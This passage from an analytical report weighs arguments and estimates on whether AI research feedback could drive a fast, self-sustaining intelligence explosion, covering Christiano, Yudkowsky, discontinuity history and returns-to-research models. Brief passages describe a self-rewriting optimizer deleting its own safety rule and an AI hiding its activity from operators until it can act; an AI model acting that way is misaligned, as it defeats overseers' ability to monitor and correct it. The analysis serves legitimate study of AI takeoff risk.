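None of the theorems proves that real AI systems have a competence threshold. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that one exists and leave open whether the change would be sharp or gradual. A system that can reach every program also won't necessarily find a better one. The proof works by trying possible contents in order of length, with an evaluator that accepts everything, which would be a hopelessly slow way to improve an AI model.

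The assumption of self-containment excludes the most practical route to a successor. A model working at an AI company may have the relevant code and weights in files, and it can use them to train another model without simulating itself. Human engineers already build AI systems without a complete description of their own brains. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system given its own code from outside does not need the self-describing structure, but they still count it as dependent on external support. That distinction matters for autonomy in their sense, but it gives no assurance about a mild optimizer with access to a company's files.

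The same theory has a more direct consequence for mild optimizers that can rewrite themselves. Because an introspective program can reach every possible program, any safety rule in its own code, such as a quantilizer's rule for sampling actions, can disappear through some sequence of rewrites. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a permanent rule needs enforcement from outside the program, for example by hardware or an institution. This shows only that the code can't make removal impossible, not that a quantilizer would be likely to remove its own rule.

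Zhang and colleagues find only "quasi-introspection" in current language models. The experiments they review give conflicting results about how much models know about themselves. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour. Another, which covered 21 models, found no such advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak introspection helps explain why methods such as Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers, stop improving after a few rounds. But they also say that progress can stall because models lose quality when they train on text from earlier models, so a plateau is not good evidence that a lack of introspection is holding models back.

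### Whether weaker systems contribute little

Even if there is a threshold, systems below it may be useful to people who have the ability those systems lack. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that AI will be able to speed up research somewhat before it can speed it up enormously. Christiano's positive case for gradual progress starts from the same point. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic merged, although the company said AI could not yet develop its successor alone. The premise that weaker systems contribute little is hard to defend for systems that work with people.

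A supporter of the threshold could answer that people still supply the judgement that matters, and that the same model would fail if it had to work alone. This may well be true, but it defends only a competence threshold for a single system. A supporter who gives this answer concedes that AI can have more than a minimal effect on AI progress before the threshold, so the threshold no longer marks a jump from almost no effect to a very large one.

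### Whether successors keep up

Good's argument works only if every machine in the series can design a better one. The philosopher David Chalmers singled out this step as the "proportionality thesis", which Yudkowsky quotes in his 2013 paper. The thesis is that, for systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

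Write g(x) for the ability of the best system that a system of ability x can design. A system can build a stronger successor if g(x) is greater than x. The proportionality thesis then becomes:

g(x + δ) = g(x) + δ

If a system that scores 100 can design one that scores 105, that successor can design one that scores 110, which can in turn design one that scores 115. Improvement continues as long as the thesis holds, but each generation adds the same 5 points. For an explosion in time, each generation would also have to take less time than the last.

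The thesis also implies no threshold within the class of systems it covers. The difference between g(x) and x is the same for all of them, so either every system in the class can build a stronger successor or none can. A threshold could exist only at the edge of the class, and we would need a separate argument for where that edge is and why it is sharp.

A threshold appears if one more point in the designer's score adds more than one point to the design's score. Suppose g(x) = 1.2x − 20. A system that scores 100 can design a successor that scores at most 100. One that scores 99 can reach only 98.8, so its best option is to copy itself. One that scores 101 can reach 101.2, and its successors gain more each time. The threshold is exactly 100, but the first gain just above it is tiny. If an extra point in the designer adds less than one point to the design, the scores approach a ceiling, as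 in the fizzling series described earlier, where g(x) = 0.4x + 70.

### Whether difficulty outruns ability

Improvements may also become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them. In Yudkowsky's version of this objection, many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. If self-improvement is like this, an AI that spends an amount of work w on improving itself gains only about log(w). Reinvesting that gain adds very little, so self-improvement fizzles out however intelligent the AI was at the start. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the return is 6.908 at first and 6.915 after reinvestment, and further rounds change it by less than 0.0001.

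Yudkowsky's reply again relies on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though it might have if each gain in intelligence needed exponentially more effort. He also pointed out that humans have never been able to use their discoveries to make their brains larger or faster, while an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own hardware and algorithms. He called the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and Christiano's objection applies to it too. If evolution was not selecting steadily for intelligence, the time between species is a poor measure of how hard intelligence was to improve.

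AI Impacts objects that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate events. The group would want quantitative models showing unusually strong feedback before expecting an exception. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to supply that kind of evidence.

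## The argument for gradual contribution

AI could gradually become able to build better AI, even if the feedback eventually proves strong. The best-known argument for this is in Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), where "takeoff" means the passage from AI about as able as people to AI that is far more able. Christiano argued that before anyone has AI that speeds up research enormously, someone will have AI that speeds it up somewhat. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side.

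### Christiano's premises

Christiano starts from the fact that many people are trying to build AI that improves AI, and he expects them to spend heavily on it. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on computer hardware research, and he expected spending to reach trillions. Heavy spending uses up the easy gains, whereas in a field that has had little money, one rich newcomer can leap ahead of everyone else. Christiano suggested that this could explain AI's sudden progress in the board game Go, where DeepMind put a large team on a problem that had mostly attracted lone programmers.

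AI Impacts uses a hypothetical gun to explain why investment should smooth out thresholds in value. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second, but current guns reached only 100. Manufacturers would pay up to nearly a hundred times as much to get past 500. The new gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so value for money would not jump much, though bullet speed still would. A successor's danger depends on what it can do, regardless of what it cost to build, so this argument is less reassuring about a mild optimizer than about the economy.

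The next premise is that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes before a good one, because it is easier to make. Investors also have a reason to fund the worse version. Christiano argued that if a company could raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half that sum six months earlier to train a weaker AI that could transform the world, because its owners would have had six months of enormous profits.

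Finally, the argument requires that a slightly worse version have a slightly smaller effect. A system that doubles the speed of AI research would then come before one that multiplies it by a hundred, and people would put the weaker system to work. AI Impacts gives a reason to expect this even when AI lacks some of the necessary skills: people can supply them. Drivers used computers to navigate long before computers could drive. Some skills are harder to combine. For example, a computer's quick reactions are of little use to a person who is steering. AI research seems closer to the navigation case, since people and models already divide the work.

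### Fast progress with every stage present

Christiano's "slow takeoff" is fast by ordinary standards. *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines it as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise almost any takeoff would count as slow, since a year in which the economy doubles is normally also the last year of a four-year period in which it at least doubled. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, which Christiano took as the present rate, doubling takes about 23 years.

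AI research itself could speed up much more sharply. In a written exchange with Yudkowsky in 2021, Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field, then doubling it again six months later and a third time three months after that. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, research would go from twice its original speed to 64 times in less than a year. It would still pass through 4, 8, 16 and 32 times, though the later stages would last only weeks. Christiano thinks it unlikely that AI would hardly affect research until it suddenly made it 64 times faster.

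He was not certain of this either. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance.

### A new loop among old ones

In the forum discussion of Christiano's essay, one reader thought that self-improvement should at least change the shape of the curve because, unlike with earlier technologies, the improver and the thing it improves are the same. Another participant asked where the change would come from. An AI that can work out that it needs better computer chips, and design them, will arrive when engineers are already working hard on chips with the help of less general AI, so its designs will add to theirs. The same goes for training methods, and for the commercial loop in which companies sell AI and spend the income on more computing power.

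A simple example shows how the new loop could join the old ones. Suppose human researchers contribute 100 units of improvement every month. AI contributes 12.5 units a month in the first year and doubles its contribution each year, so it matches the humans in the fourth. Over six years, total monthly progress goes from 112.5 units to 125, 150, 200, 300 and 500. Annual growth in the total rises from 33% in the fourth year to 50% and 67% in the next two, but by then AI has been making a noticeable contribution for years.

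For AI to take over abruptly, its contribution would have to grow much faster. If it doubled every ten seconds, it would go from 1% of the human contribution to all of it in a little over a minute. Christiano asked why AI would overtake people only once it could improve that quickly, when a loop with a doubling time of about a year would be enough to overtake them earlier. He made the same point about human history, where he thinks culture overtook biological evolution as the main source of change roughly when the two were equally fast.

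This argument is good evidence against a sudden takeover if AI's contribution has been growing steadily. It doesn't rule out a new ability that changes the growth rate just before the crossing. The loop can also start small and become large, as in the example, where AI's share of progress rises from 11% to 80% in five years.

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford University, went further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and dropped the idea of a single self-improving system. He described AI research as a collection of tasks, such as gathering data, designing models and testing them, each of which developers can automate with a specialized tool. Better tools help people build other tools, so research can speed up, and eventually become almost fully automatic, without any system that inspects and rewrites itself. The whole collection of tools, including those that develop new tools,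 would provide a broad range of abilities.

If development goes this way, there may be no moment when one machine "learns to improve itself". Still, Drexler's account shows only that such a machine is unnecessary, and companies may build one anyway because a single agent that does a whole job is convenient. Better shared tools would also bring a mild optimizer closer to building a successor, since it could use them for steps it couldn't do itself.

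### Friction in the loop

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models have become central to AI development but predicts that friction will prevent a takeoff. He says a true explosion needs a closed loop of models improving models, with larger gains each time and no loss of efficiency. He expects losses to undermine all of this and thinks progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

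One source of loss is that AI agents do best when they have a single number to improve, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful. Lambert attributes more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training to the last 1–3% of performance, which developers have to gain without damaging the model's other abilities. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which Lambert sees as a very different skill from improving one number. AutoML, a field that promised to search automatically for better model designs, attracted great excitement during Lambert's doctoral studies from 2017 to 2022 but never changed how Lambert worked.

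Another difficulty is coordination. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and fewer still for 300. Agents based on similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that describes how much working in parallel can speed up a job. If a tenth of the job has to happen in sequence, extra workers can't make the whole job more than ten times faster. Lambert also expects people to keep deciding who gets the computing power, though this slows progress less than the other frictions.

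The essay doesn't estimate how much improvement this friction removes, so it can't establish that progress will be linear. A loop can lose half of each gain and still have a feedback strength above one. The limits may also change, since a person who can't assign 300 tasks a day could have a model do it, although Lambert expects models to run into the same problem.

The difficulty of the last few per cent is most useful for a mild optimizer that is itself a leading model, because its successor would have to beat a system that experts had tuned very carefully. An older system could build a successor stronger than itself with a much cruder recipe.

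### How often past technologies jumped

If slightly worse versions usually come first, sudden leaps should be rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs. It measures each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new invention brings it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

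AI Impacts counted every jump of at least ten years and called those of 100 years or more "large". Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump, and 15 had a large one. Many of these jumps came from sparse or irregular data, so the researchers also judged which were "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

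Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first and second working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of the First World War
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a material that superconducts at over 90 kelvin

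Large, robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points on average but 14% of all progress. They appeared in 32% of the trends. AI Impacts chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are rough upper bounds for similar technologies. Even so, Grace found discontinuities more common than she had expected.

The kind of measure made a large difference:

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more |
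|---|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as ship size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other kinds | 8 | 5 | 4 |

A product's features are desirable, but its performance is closer to what makers and buyers mainly want. The absence of large jumps in performance therefore fits Christiano's view that concentrated effort makes progress smoother, though the evidence covers only six trends.

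Two of the 38 trends concerned AI: the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rates of image-recognition systems. Neither jumped ten years ahead of its trend. But ten years is a coarse test for a field that changes as fast as AI. A model three years ahead of the trend would not count as a discontinuity, yet it might be able to build a successor when the previous model could not.

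The result also depends on the expected growth curve. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But British warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it becomes vertical at a finite date, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. A strong feedback loop in AI research could produce a similar curve. Capability might then rise extremely fast without departing from its trend, and a count of discontinuities would miss the rise.

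Transatlantic flight is the closest parallel to a competence threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying farther since 1903, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The first to do so, in 1919, averaged around four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. Steady progress in speed and range produced a sudden jump in the record for crossing the ocean because a crossing needed enough of both. Building a successor could produce a similar jump if it requires many skills at once.

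Grace points out that observers could have predicted some of these jumps. An unpowered missile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far above the speed of any plane at the time. Anyone who saw rockets gaining on planes could have worked out that the first missile with enough range would break the speed record by a wide margin. Developers could likewise track the separate skills that building a successor requires, even if every complete attempt still failed.

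Discontinuities also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress rather than a return to the old rate.

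The record of past technologies makes a large jump in AI somewhat unlikely, before we consider any details of AI. We can't infer much more from it, because none of these technologies, telegraph cables included, helped to research or design its successors.

### Unused precursors and missing pieces

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay at length in the 2021 exchange. He accepted that some part of any technology's development is continuous, but denied that the technology's effects must be continuous too. The first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction had almost been able to do so an hour earlier. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower.

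One of Yudkowsky's replies is that weaker systems may exist but go largely unused. He thought laws and bureaucracy would keep most new AI from affecting the economy, so growth would stay near 5% a year until AI suddenly ended the world. He said that by 2021 researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He also expected research prototypes to be much more advanced than anything on sale.

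This is a serious objection to measuring takeoff by economic growth. It is much weaker against gradual contribution to AI research, because a laboratory doesn't need a regulator's approval to let a model write its code. Christiano conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research and then one day became willing. The gradual account therefore depends on laboratories continuing to use each improvement as it comes. A long ban on AI-assisted research that was suddenly repealed could create the gap that Christiano considers unlikely.

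Yudkowsky also argued that a precursor may be hard to recognize. An AI that could hide 95% of its activity would have reason to wait, while one sure of hiding everything could act. Operators might see only good behaviour from both until the second acted. If so, a gradual rise in ability would give less warning than Christiano's argument suggests.

Yudkowsky's most important reply is that a system with nearly all the necessary parts may have almost none of the effect. Besides the comparison with chimpanzees, he gave the example of Bitcoin. Nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year earlier with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He argued that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, likewise added only a little to existing methods yet broke the trend in playing strength. Christiano expected progress in Go to look regular if one plotted playing strength against time or research spending,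 but neither of them produced that graph, and Christiano admitted he did not know the history in much detail.

These examples show that a missing piece can matter enormously, but Yudkowsky picked them because they were striking, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. The history of flight also partly supports Christiano. The Wright brothers crossed a threshold when they first flew, but their aircraft flew only hundreds of feet, and nobody flew the Atlantic non-stop for another 16 years. For Christiano, the key question is whether the first working version of a technology arrives before or after the point where the technology would be a very big deal. Crossing a narrow threshold does less harm if the first system beyond it is slow, expensive and unreliable.

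Christiano wrote that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that a chain reaction behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001, and that the mediocre stage might last a month or even an hour. But the length of that stage would depend on the generation time as well as the factor, as with the Chicago reactor.

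The two also disagreed about how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance by the end of 2025, and Christiano less than 4%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better. But progress still passed through an intermediate stage, as a Google DeepMind system had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier. Christiano did better on programming, where he predicted that gradually improving assistants would speed up coding considerably before AI became extremely powerful.

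### The disputed premise

Both sides agree that weaker AI comes before stronger AI and that progress could be very fast. They disagree about whether a slightly weaker system contributes only slightly less, which depends largely on who works alongside it.

Suppose that building a successor takes ten kinds of work. In a laboratory, a model contributes more with each kind it learns, because people can do the rest. If the model works alone and no outside tool can do the kinds it hasn't learned, it can't build a successor until it has learned all ten. Christiano measures the combined output of people and AI, which can rise smoothly for years while every model still fails to build a successor alone.

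His premise is therefore well supported for AI research as a whole, especially now that laboratories use AI for so much of their work. The premise gives much less reason to expect gradual change in what one unsupervised mild optimizer can build. But by the time such a system acquires its last missing skill, people working with similar models may already have built something stronger.

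## When AI research feeds back strongly enough to sustain itself

How soon people and AI together build something stronger depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. Economists had an equation for this balance long before AI did any research, and most recent work on self-sustaining acceleration starts from that equation.

### Jones's law of idea production

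*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) presents a modified growth model in which progress becomes harder as knowledge accumulates. The model could explain why economic growth had stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers had grown exponentially. Many other models of the time implied that more research effort should make an economy grow faster.

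To apply the model to AI, let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a fixed amount of computing power, and let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. Jones's law is then:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up as research effort increases. It is normally at most one because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

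Suppose λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or about 1.52. Doubling the efficiency of the software multiplies it by 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, so with a fixed staff progress keeps slowing down. To hold the growth rate steady, effort has to grow just fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty. This happens when λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives the return to research, r:

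r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E)

In the example, r is 1.2, so each doubling of effort brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency. The formula is useful because, if progress has been fairly steady, it requires only two growth rates, not separate measurements of λ and β.

### Replacing researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Research effort is then the available computing power, c, multiplied by efficiency, A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Putting E = cA into Jones's law gives:

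growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

With a fixed amount of computing power, only the last factor changes. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is less than β, it falls, and if the two are equal, growth is exponential. Since λ > β is the same condition as r > 1, the critical value of r is exactly one.

In the example, each doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52. It also makes ideas harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 0.71. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by about 7% with each doubling. If β were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the growth rate would fall by about 7% with each doubling.

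Over several years this makes a large difference. Suppose efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research. With λ − β = 0.1, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about nine years, so some limit that the equation leaves out would have to end the acceleration before then. Over the same nine years, efficiency grows about 1,000-fold with λ − β = −0.1 and about 22,000-fold in the exponential case.

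Ord derives the same condition but uses r for 1 + λ − β, which is 1.1 in the example. That quantity also has a critical value of one but otherwise differs from λ/β, so values of "r" from different papers are not always comparable.

Ord also points out that the equation describes an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no smarter. Cheaper copies of the same system would not count as a stronger successor, which has to be more capable. However, developers can use more efficient training to make a larger, more capable model for the same cost, and Forethought notes that developers are generally more excited about this than about making existing models cheaper. Ord regards the equation as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on its own intelligence.

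### Estimates from past software progress

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain r with a simple model in a March 2025 Forethought study. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so that the same hardware can run two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. In this case r is about 0.63. If the second and third doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and r is about 1.7. If that pattern continued, all further doublings would fit into the first eight months.

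Before AI takes over the work, researchers can try to estimate r by comparing past software progress with the growth of human research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho did this for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). All three worked at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. The table combines their results with other estimates that Forethought and Epoch AI give for comparison.

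| Field | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | Research spending, adjusted for wages | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | Authors of relevant papers | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Authors of relevant papers | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | Authors of relevant papers | 1.6 |
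| Boolean satisfiability (a logic problem) | Authors of relevant papers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | Programming jobs and computer science degrees | About 4 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | Research spending | About 5 |

Forethought focuses mainly on image recognition, where r has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. It then adjusts this upward. Combining better training methods with other improvements, such as techniques that make a finished model run faster, might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency measures mostly don't capture, might double it again. This gives a best guess for r of between about 1 and 4. But past software progress took place while computing power was growing fast, so Forethought lowers its best guess to between about 0.5 and 2 for a future with fixed hardware.

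Each doubling of software capacity would take twice as long as the one before at the bottom of that range, and about 71% as long at the top. Forethought concludes that accelerating progress is "at least decently likely" once AI can do all the research. But both upward adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and without them several of the central estimates are close to one.

Software could still improve quickly with r below one. If it doubled in a month when AI took over and r were 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings would be roughly a thirtyfold improvement in less than a year, which Forethought compares to the current annual growth in AI capacity from software and hardware combined. With r = 3, the same four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The critical value separates progress that speeds up from progress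 that slows down, but a mild optimizer could gain access to far better tools on either side of it.

### Why past returns may mislead

Deciding whose work to count as research effort is difficult. Erdil and colleagues point out that for a chess program, one could count only the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count usually grows much faster, and faster growth in effort lowers the estimated return.

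Ho and Whitfill (2025) had this problem with language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. When they measured effort by the number of papers on language processing and deep learning, the central estimate of r was higher than for image recognition, and the whole 90% range was above one. But this count leaves out ideas from other fields. Many language models use residual connections, for example, which owe a lot to computer vision research.

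They then measured effort at OpenAI instead. Its spending on computing power had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing power gets two thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency tripled each year, so r is about 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so the true value of r could be higher. So two defensible ways of counting effort in the same field put r on opposite sides of the critical value.

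The data on progress are also thin. For four of the fields in the table, Erdil and colleagues had only a single average rate of improvement over several years. Stockfish's progress is much better documented because its developers estimate how much each change affects playing strength, so Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the chess estimate the most weight. That estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which puts it only slightly more than one standard error below the critical value.

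Even good data may not show how research effort and progress are related. Erdil and colleagues found that in practice no measure of effort may fit the record significantly better than the assumption that λ = 0, which would mean that effort has no effect on progress. Since nobody believes that, the finding shows how hard it is to estimate the exact value of λ from these records, though the ratio λ/β is somewhat easier to estimate.

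The estimates also don't measure the quantity used in the equation. Replacing E with cA assumes that better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. But the image-recognition estimate measures how much computation it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement-learning estimate measures how much data it takes. Epoch AI warns that for such measures, the threshold r = 1 doesn't always have much significance.

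Ho and Whitfill's more basic objection is that Jones designed the law for an economy whose research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Automated research could increase effort by several orders of magnitude in a few years. Under the law, there is no limit on how much research can happen at once, so enough AI researchers would make software improve without limit almost immediately. In reality, they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current state of the software limits how much extra effort can achieve, but its parameters are harder to estimate. A shortage of computing power for experiments would also lower the returns. In one simple version of the model, it cuts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates to a third, which puts them below one.

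The historical record is therefore compatible with either outcome. Estimated returns in software are several times those in the economy as a whole, which is evidence against dismissing strong feedback as absurd. The record is much less useful for deciding whether returns to AI research are above or below one.

### Feedback with people still involved

Equations with E = cA describe a period when AI does all the research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues developed a condition that also applies while people and AI share the work. In their model, research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. An elasticity measures the strength of each link as the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%.

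Let k be the elasticity of AI capability with respect to the efficiency of algorithms, and let s be the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capability. Now suppose the efficiency of algorithms, A, rises by 1%. Capability rises by k%, research effort by s × k%, and the amount of new improvement per month by λ × s × k%. The rise in A also has a direct effect of (1 − β)% on new improvement, because a 1% gain is larger in absolute terms when A is larger, but ideas are harder to find. Progress accelerates if new improvement rises by more than the original 1%:

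(1 − β) + λ × s × k > 1

Subtracting (1 − β) from both sides and dividing by β gives a simpler condition:

(λ/β) × s × k > 1

The left-hand side, the feedback strength, is the return to research (r) multiplied by the response of research effort to capability (s) and the response of capability to better algorithms (k). If AI did all the research and its effort grew in proportion to efficiency, s × k would equal one and the feedback strength would equal r. If AI contributes little to research, s is small, and the feedback can be weak even when r is high.

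Because the elasticities are multiplied together, one low value can keep the loop from sustaining itself even when another is high. For example, a return to research of 2 is not enough if AI research effort responds only a quarter as strongly as it would need to. Different combinations of values can also produce the same feedback strength, so no single measurement can settle the question.

### The 15% and 9% figures

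Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. They used an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, meaning that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third. They assumed that research effort was also tripling, because staff numbers at leading companies had been growing two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

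Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Because elasticities measure proportional changes, they defined capability as the exponential of the ECI score, so that each added point multiplies capability by the same factor. They compared the scores of many models with the computing power used to train them and found an elasticity of about 6.5, which means that tripling training compute adds about 7 points (6.5 × ln 3). They assumed that tripling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, though they cite evidence that better algorithms help large models more than small ones.

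They had almost no evidence for s, the response of research effort to capability, so they worked out how large it would have to be:

1 × s × 6.5 > 1, so s > 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15

Progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional ECI point adds more than about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the critical value if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

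Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 ECI points. At the critical value of s, those points triple research effort, which is just enough to triple efficiency again if the return to research is 1. If each point increased research effort by less, the next round of improvement would be smaller.

To see how close AI companies might be, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's staff had more recently reported a fourfold uplift, meaning that AI multiplied their output by four. If research effort had grown by the same factor, the average gain per point would be:

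ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9%

That gives a feedback strength of about 0.56, clearly below one. At that strength, tripling the efficiency of algorithms would increase research effort by only about 86%. The comparison isn't exact, because the fourfold figure comes from staff using Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points come from a different model.

### How far the estimate could move

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is based on what staff said about their own work, and an engineer who completes tasks four times as fast does not make the whole laboratory four times as productive. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. If labour accounted for a third of research effort, quadrupling its output would raise total effort by only about 59%. The gain per ECI point would then be about 3%, and the feedback strength about 0.19.

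Another way of estimating s supports the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues treat a rise in capability as equivalent to running more AI researchers. Older data on the trade-off between a better model and more computing power at run time suggest that one ECI point is equivalent to raising the logarithm of the number of AI researchers by about 0.15 to 0.3. Multiplying this figure by AI researchers' share of total research spending, including the computing power they run on, gives s. To reach the critical value of 0.15, that share would have to be about 50% with the high figure and slightly over 100% with the low one. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think spending on AI researchers is probably still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

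However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal use of coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also expect newer models to add more to research productivity per point than older ones did. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

An average over 16 points can easily hide such a rise. Suppose the uplift was 1.2 after the first eight points and reached four after the next eight. It would have grown by about 2% per point in the first half and about 15% in the second, so a laboratory could already be at the critical value while its average was still 9%. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the available data. The gain from the latest point matters more than the average since 2025 for deciding whether progress is self-sustaining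 now.

The critical value itself could also be wrong, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collected vary a lot. The table shows how the critical value changes when we replace their figure but still assume that research effort triples every year.

| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Critical gain in research effort per ECI point |
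|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (initial training of the largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all of AI development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all of AI development) | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. If that estimate is right and research effort has only been tripling, the critical value is about 7%. The 9% figure would be above that value, and the feedback strength would be about 1.2 instead of 0.56.

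Faster growth in research effort has the opposite effect. If effort had grown fivefold a year while algorithms still became only three times as efficient, the return to research would be 0.68 and the critical value about 23%. OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests effort is now growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. But they caution that the formula for the return to research holds only while progress is steady. A recent jump in effort may not have produced its improvements yet, so dividing the old rate of progress by the new growth in effort would make the return look too low.

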